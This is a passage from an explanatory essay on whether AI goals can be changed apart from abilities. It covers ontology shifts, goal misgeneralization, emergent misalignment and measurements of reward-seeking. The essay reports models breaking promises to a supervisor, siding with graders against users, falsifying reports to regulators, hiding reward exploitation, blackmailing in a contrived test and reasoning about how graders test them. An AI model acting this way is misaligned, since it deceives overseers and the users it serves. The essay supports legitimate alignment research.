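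One could also deny that a goal has to rank complete physical states. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls that assumption "reductive utility" and argues against it. If a system instead valued the truth of ordinary statements, such as "this ring contains a diamond", new physics wouldn't automatically disturb its goal. But the system would still have to decide whether a carbon-14 crystal made the statement true.

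### Will different minds form the same concepts?

If capable minds tend to arrive at similar concepts, a system's new ontology would probably include something close to our idea of a diamond, and the goal could attach to that. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one can count on this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden concepts. Each agent's concept must fully account for the connection between the two parts. Alice can then be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

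- *Mediation*: once you know the concept's value, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

Temperature is a good example. In a gas that has settled down, you can measure the temperature of the whole from any sizeable portion. Two distant portions have nothing else in common, because their molecules otherwise move independently.

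Each portion reveals the temperature, so both portions share that information. Bob's concept accounts for everything they share, so anyone who knows its value can work out the temperature. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his concept, so Alice's concept is guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if it can be worked out from each portion alone.

The result also holds approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell note that such concepts don't always exist. "Diamond" probably comes close, since you can usually tell from one corner of a crystal what the rest is. "Intact" fits poorly, because you can't tell the state of the bottles from the cardboard. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions. A new theory usually agrees with the old one about familiar cases and disagrees about strange ones, so the guarantee is weakest in the strange cases, where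 it is most needed.

The experimental evidence for convergence has become more qualified. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when two representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that a picture no longer matched its caption, and measuring the score produced by chance alone.

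Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items were close neighbours. Among 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours by chance (10/999).

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between networks extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the paper finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In more capable networks, these links tended to connect more of the same items, but their lengths matched much less. For a diamond maker, this could mean that its concept and ours group the same stones together but put the boundary in different places. That would hardly matter for ordinary stones, but it could matter a lot for a system that searches for the easiest thing to make that still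 counts as a diamond.

Two other works give further reasons for caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they converge in how they represent their inputs, but not in the computations that turn those inputs into decisions. Untrained models with random weights were even more similar to each other than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence doesn't settle what a representation refers to. Two networks that had only ever seen real diamonds could agree perfectly, and it would still be unclear whether their shared concept was "diamond" or "clear, sparkling stone".

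### When values become simpler

So far, the system has tried to keep its old goal as closely as it can. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process that could change the goal much more, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians did it with morality when they replaced many separate intuitions with concern for total welfare.

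Ngo thinks the process trades off simplicity against *conservatism*, or keeping existing values. An AI that at first valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that valued looking trustworthy and having emotional connections with people might come to value influence over them. Values can also narrow. An AI that valued resources might come to value only money if it trained only in settings where money was the sole resource.

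A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would ever replace them with a simpler value W that sums them up. W is only a convenient shortcut, and the agent should keep checking it against what it really cares about. Someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute doesn't stop wanting that when they learn what the whole machine is for.

Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to check against. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory changed what "fit" meant, so it did more than summarise the earlier idea. Similarly, a rule against lying may not settle what counts as a lie until the agent has a broader principle for interpreting the rule.

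Each of them seems right about a different kind of case. The speed of the gear is as clear after the discovery as before, so there is no reason to change that goal. "Intact" was clear only until the robot learned about bottles. New concepts keep raising questions that the old goal doesn't settle. A simple principle that settles them all at once will be tempting but risky, because it may also change answers that were already clear. For example, a robot that simplified "intact and on time" to "no complaints" could meet its goal by discarding the complaint forms.

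Ngo admits that this is very speculative. He also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would simplify its values into something absurd, such as filling the universe with tiny shapes. Its earlier self would find that goal alien, and even a moderately conservative system would resist so large a change.

### A conflict in principle?

AIXI shows that a system can form new representations without limit and still keep a fixed goal. Its goal concerns only its reward, so what counts as success stays clear even if it replaces its whole model of the universe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build such an agent care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it.

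A goal about the world can survive too, provided the new concepts don't divide anything the goal treated as a single case. Learning that heat is molecular motion doesn't make it unclear which of two rooms is warmer. The goal becomes unclear when the system finds a difference between two things that the goal had always scored the same, such as a box with whole bottles and a box with broken ones. The old scores don't determine how much the difference matters, so that has to be decided some other way.

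The way a goal is extended to new concepts can also be fixed in advance. De Blanc imagined that programmers would choose a whole family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. They could instead install a permanent rule for handling new cases, such as staying close to past examples or asking the depot's owner. The system would then have a fixed way of extending its goal but no complete list of scores. So a system can, in principle, form new concepts and keep its goal. But it seems impossible to write a goal entirely in today's concepts that covers every distinction the system will ever discover.

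The design problem is harder when the person who set the goal has no preference for the system to discover. The depot's owner always wanted the bottles to arrive whole, so a robot that asked would get a clear reply, even though the makers left this out of the scores. Someone who ordered a mountain of diamonds in 1900, before anyone knew about isotopes, had no opinion about whether diamond made of carbon-14 would count. An AI that worked out exactly what this customer had meant would still have to decide whether to include it.

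## In trained models, can goals be changed without changing abilities?

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which determine both what the model can do and what it tends to do. Unlike the depot robot, the model has no separate file of scores. So even if the orthogonality thesis is true, engineers may not be able to change a trained model's goal without changing its abilities.

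"The goal" is also less clear in a trained system. It could mean what the developer wants, such as honest and useful answers. It could also mean the reward used in training, which might come from an automated *grader* that checks whether the model's code passes some tests, or what the finished model has learned to pursue. For the depot robot, these were all the same list of scores. In a trained system they can differ. Even when the reward is exactly what the developer wanted, the model may learn to pursue something else.

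### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes an action more likely if it leads to reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies.

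They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong target. To decide whether an agent is pursuing any target at all, they ask whether its path is more probable for a goal-seeking agent than for an arbitrary policy. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here τ is the path, and R is a reward that the agent might be trying to maximise. Suppose an agent runs past a coin to the far wall. If an agent seeking the wall would take that path half the time and one seeking the coin would take it one time in 500, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, then the agent is 250 times as likely to be seeking the wall as the coin.

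In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, the reward had been the same whether the agent followed colour or shape, just as the depot robot's scores were the same whether bottles were whole or broken. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing. It now seemed to treat keys more like a goal than a way to open chests.

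These agents are tiny by current standards, but they show that the same skills can serve different targets, which supports separability. They don't show that developers can control the target, because nobody chose the wall as the goal. Greater ability can make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased measure of reward, a more accurate world model makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

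Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. With fewer such levels, training can favor the right target only very slightly. If the coin is somewhere else in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training may get close to the maximum score without ever correcting this behavior.

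*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises an agent's worst *regret* instead of maximising its average reward. Regret on a level is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. The agent that always runs right has a tiny average regret but a regret of 10 on its worst level, so the new objective strongly penalises the habit. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst regret. However, existing training methods don't always find policies that minimise the worst regret.

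### Giving one model different aims

The easiest way to change a language model's goal is to give it a different instruction. GPT-6 Astra plays games when instructed to win and formalises proofs when instructed to do so, using the same weights for both. In this sense, a language model is a goal-conditioned system. But it follows instructions only because training gave it a disposition to do so, and further training can change that disposition too.

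In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one authority in situations where the three wanted different things. They kept the attempts that ended in the action this authority preferred, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like its own aim instead of an order. They then *fine-tuned* the model on the results, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

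On short programming tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training had to overcome that tendency.

Developers can also train a model to pursue a much stranger goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit systematic biases in the reward models that score answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They built it as a test for people who audit models for hidden objectives.

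### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the trained model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on incorrect answers in health, law, mathematics and four other subjects had similar effects.

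Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may draw on a representation of bad behaviour the model already has.

The resulting models don't always misbehave. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions, asking each question eight times. The questions covered subjects not used in training.

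| Narrow training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Bad financial advice | 34.5% |
| Bad sports advice | 27.3% |

The developers changed how a model gives financial advice, and its behaviour on other subjects changed too. This is strong evidence of entanglement, but mainly between dispositions. Whether the model also became less able is a separate question.

### An evil character or a nearby question?

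Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a change of persona. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

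*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models restored almost normal behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

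Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 questions were to the training examples. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Models that were just told to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

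The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also identified the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned.

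Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the original model's activity helped to predict which questions would get bad answers. This makes a complete change of character unlikely, since a model with a new character would presumably also behave badly on subjects far from its training examples. But the persona features could still help produce the bad behaviour, while distance from the training examples determines where it appears.

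The effect seems easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely in a model trained on insecure code, using 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recommends caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign a model almost at once, but most of this apparent change came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

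### How much ability survives?

A model that produces nonsense after fine-tuning is broken, so it isn't evidence that goals can change while abilities stay the same. Wang and colleagues therefore measured incoherence alongside misalignment. In their reinforcement learning experiments, both rose as training continued, so they used the latest version of each model in which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent (or 15% by a looser standard). When they strengthened or weakened features directly, they allowed up to 10% of answers to be incoherent.

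Within these limits, a model's dispositions changed a great deal while it continued to write coherently, but changes beyond them began to damage the writing. The measurements therefore support the view that dispositions can be changed separately from abilities, up to a point. But coherence is a weak test of ability, because a model could lose much of its skill at mathematics and still write fluent paragraphs.

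Testing a model with an exam before and after the training would not reliably show whether its abilities had changed. A model that has learned to give wrong medical advice would do badly on a medical exam even if it still knew the answers. DeepMind's separation of abilities from propensities is hard to apply here because the score reflects both.

One way round this would be to fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers in another subject and repeat the exam. If 200 examples about car maintenance restored its medical score, the medical knowledge must have survived, since the examples couldn't have taught it. The quick recoveries from emergent misalignment suggest that the score might recover, but the researchers measured the return of good behaviour, not knowledge.

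The experiments by Højmark and colleagues have a similar limitation. The researchers scored the models' coding style only on attempts that produced a valid solution, and discarded the garbled output that their training sometimes caused. The results can therefore show that a model favours a different authority when it still solves the task, but not that it solves as many tasks as before.

Models' internal activity also provides evidence of entanglement that behaviour alone might not reveal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared this activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activity differed even on the first few words of random text. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. The narrow training had evidently affected how the model processed text in general,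 even if most of its answers stayed the same.

### Whom does the model try to please?

A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these goals by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

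They didn't put the new beliefs in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that treated the claims as fact. One set of documents might say that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

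grader gap = (rate of single quotes if the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of single quotes if users want them and the grader doesn't)

A model that always uses single quotes out of habit has a gap of zero. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. Teaching both preferences matters because a model told only what the grader likes might reasonably guess that users like it too.

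The researchers checked the method on the three versions of gpt-oss-120b, whose aims they knew. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. That version's average grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints were not the public version of o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

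In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
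| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% would think that this model kept its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

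Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the rise, including better memory for the documents, and found none that accounted for it. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

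### Varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest when those pressures might favour reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge.

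For example, suppose a training run has room for 100,000 rewarded attempts, split equally among the kinds of task it covers. With 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward at most 10,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward at most 100 times. Working out what the grader will reward could work on every kind of task, so it could earn reward up to 100,000 times in either case.

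Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the outcome can depend on which strategies a model explores at the start, because early success makes a strategy more common, which leads to further success. But in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

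This is compatible with the CoinRun result, although more variety made the agent there pursue the right target. Moving the coin removes the advantage of running right because that habit then fails on some levels, whereas a competent reward-seeker does well however the levels vary. Minimising the worst regret wouldn't help either, since a reward-seeker's regret could be zero everywhere in training. Varied training may therefore replace many crude wrong goals with a single one that is much harder to detect.

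### Is "a goal" the right description?

Even the CoinRun agent didn't have a single goal. It picked up the moved coin more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have by accident, and the part of it that chose actions had learned a different target from the part that estimated future reward. Saying that its goal was to reach the right-hand end summarizes its behavior well but doesn't fully describe its internal workings.

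A single goal usually describes a language model less well. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers roughly a third of the time, and which questions drew those answers depended on subject and format. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Language models seem to have many dispositions, some of which resemble goals in some settings.

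Those that do resemble goals can still matter a great deal. A habit of using single quotes would stay the same whatever the model believed about its grader, but the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought would earn reward. That kind of flexibility is why people talk about goals. The experiment doesn't show whether reward was the checkpoint's final goal, because it might have sought reward for some further reason, such as avoiding modification.

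A developer therefore can't give a trained model a fixed goal just by writing it down. A written goal is one more input, and its effect depends on the dispositions that training produced. In one example from the o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the user's request.

Choosing the training data more carefully may not be enough to remove an unwanted trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The model had learned from examples written by another model, its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, removing the teacher's answers didn't stop the blackmail, but replacing them with a different teacher's answers did. The researchers still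 don't know which features of the examples carried the trait.

So developers have to test what a model pursues. Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence because several goals may produce it. Tests are more informative when the candidate goals conflict, as when the coin in a game level is moved or a grader rewards something other than what the user wants. But a capable model can recognise such a case as a test. When Højmark and colleagues wrote a prompt in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the user's, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.
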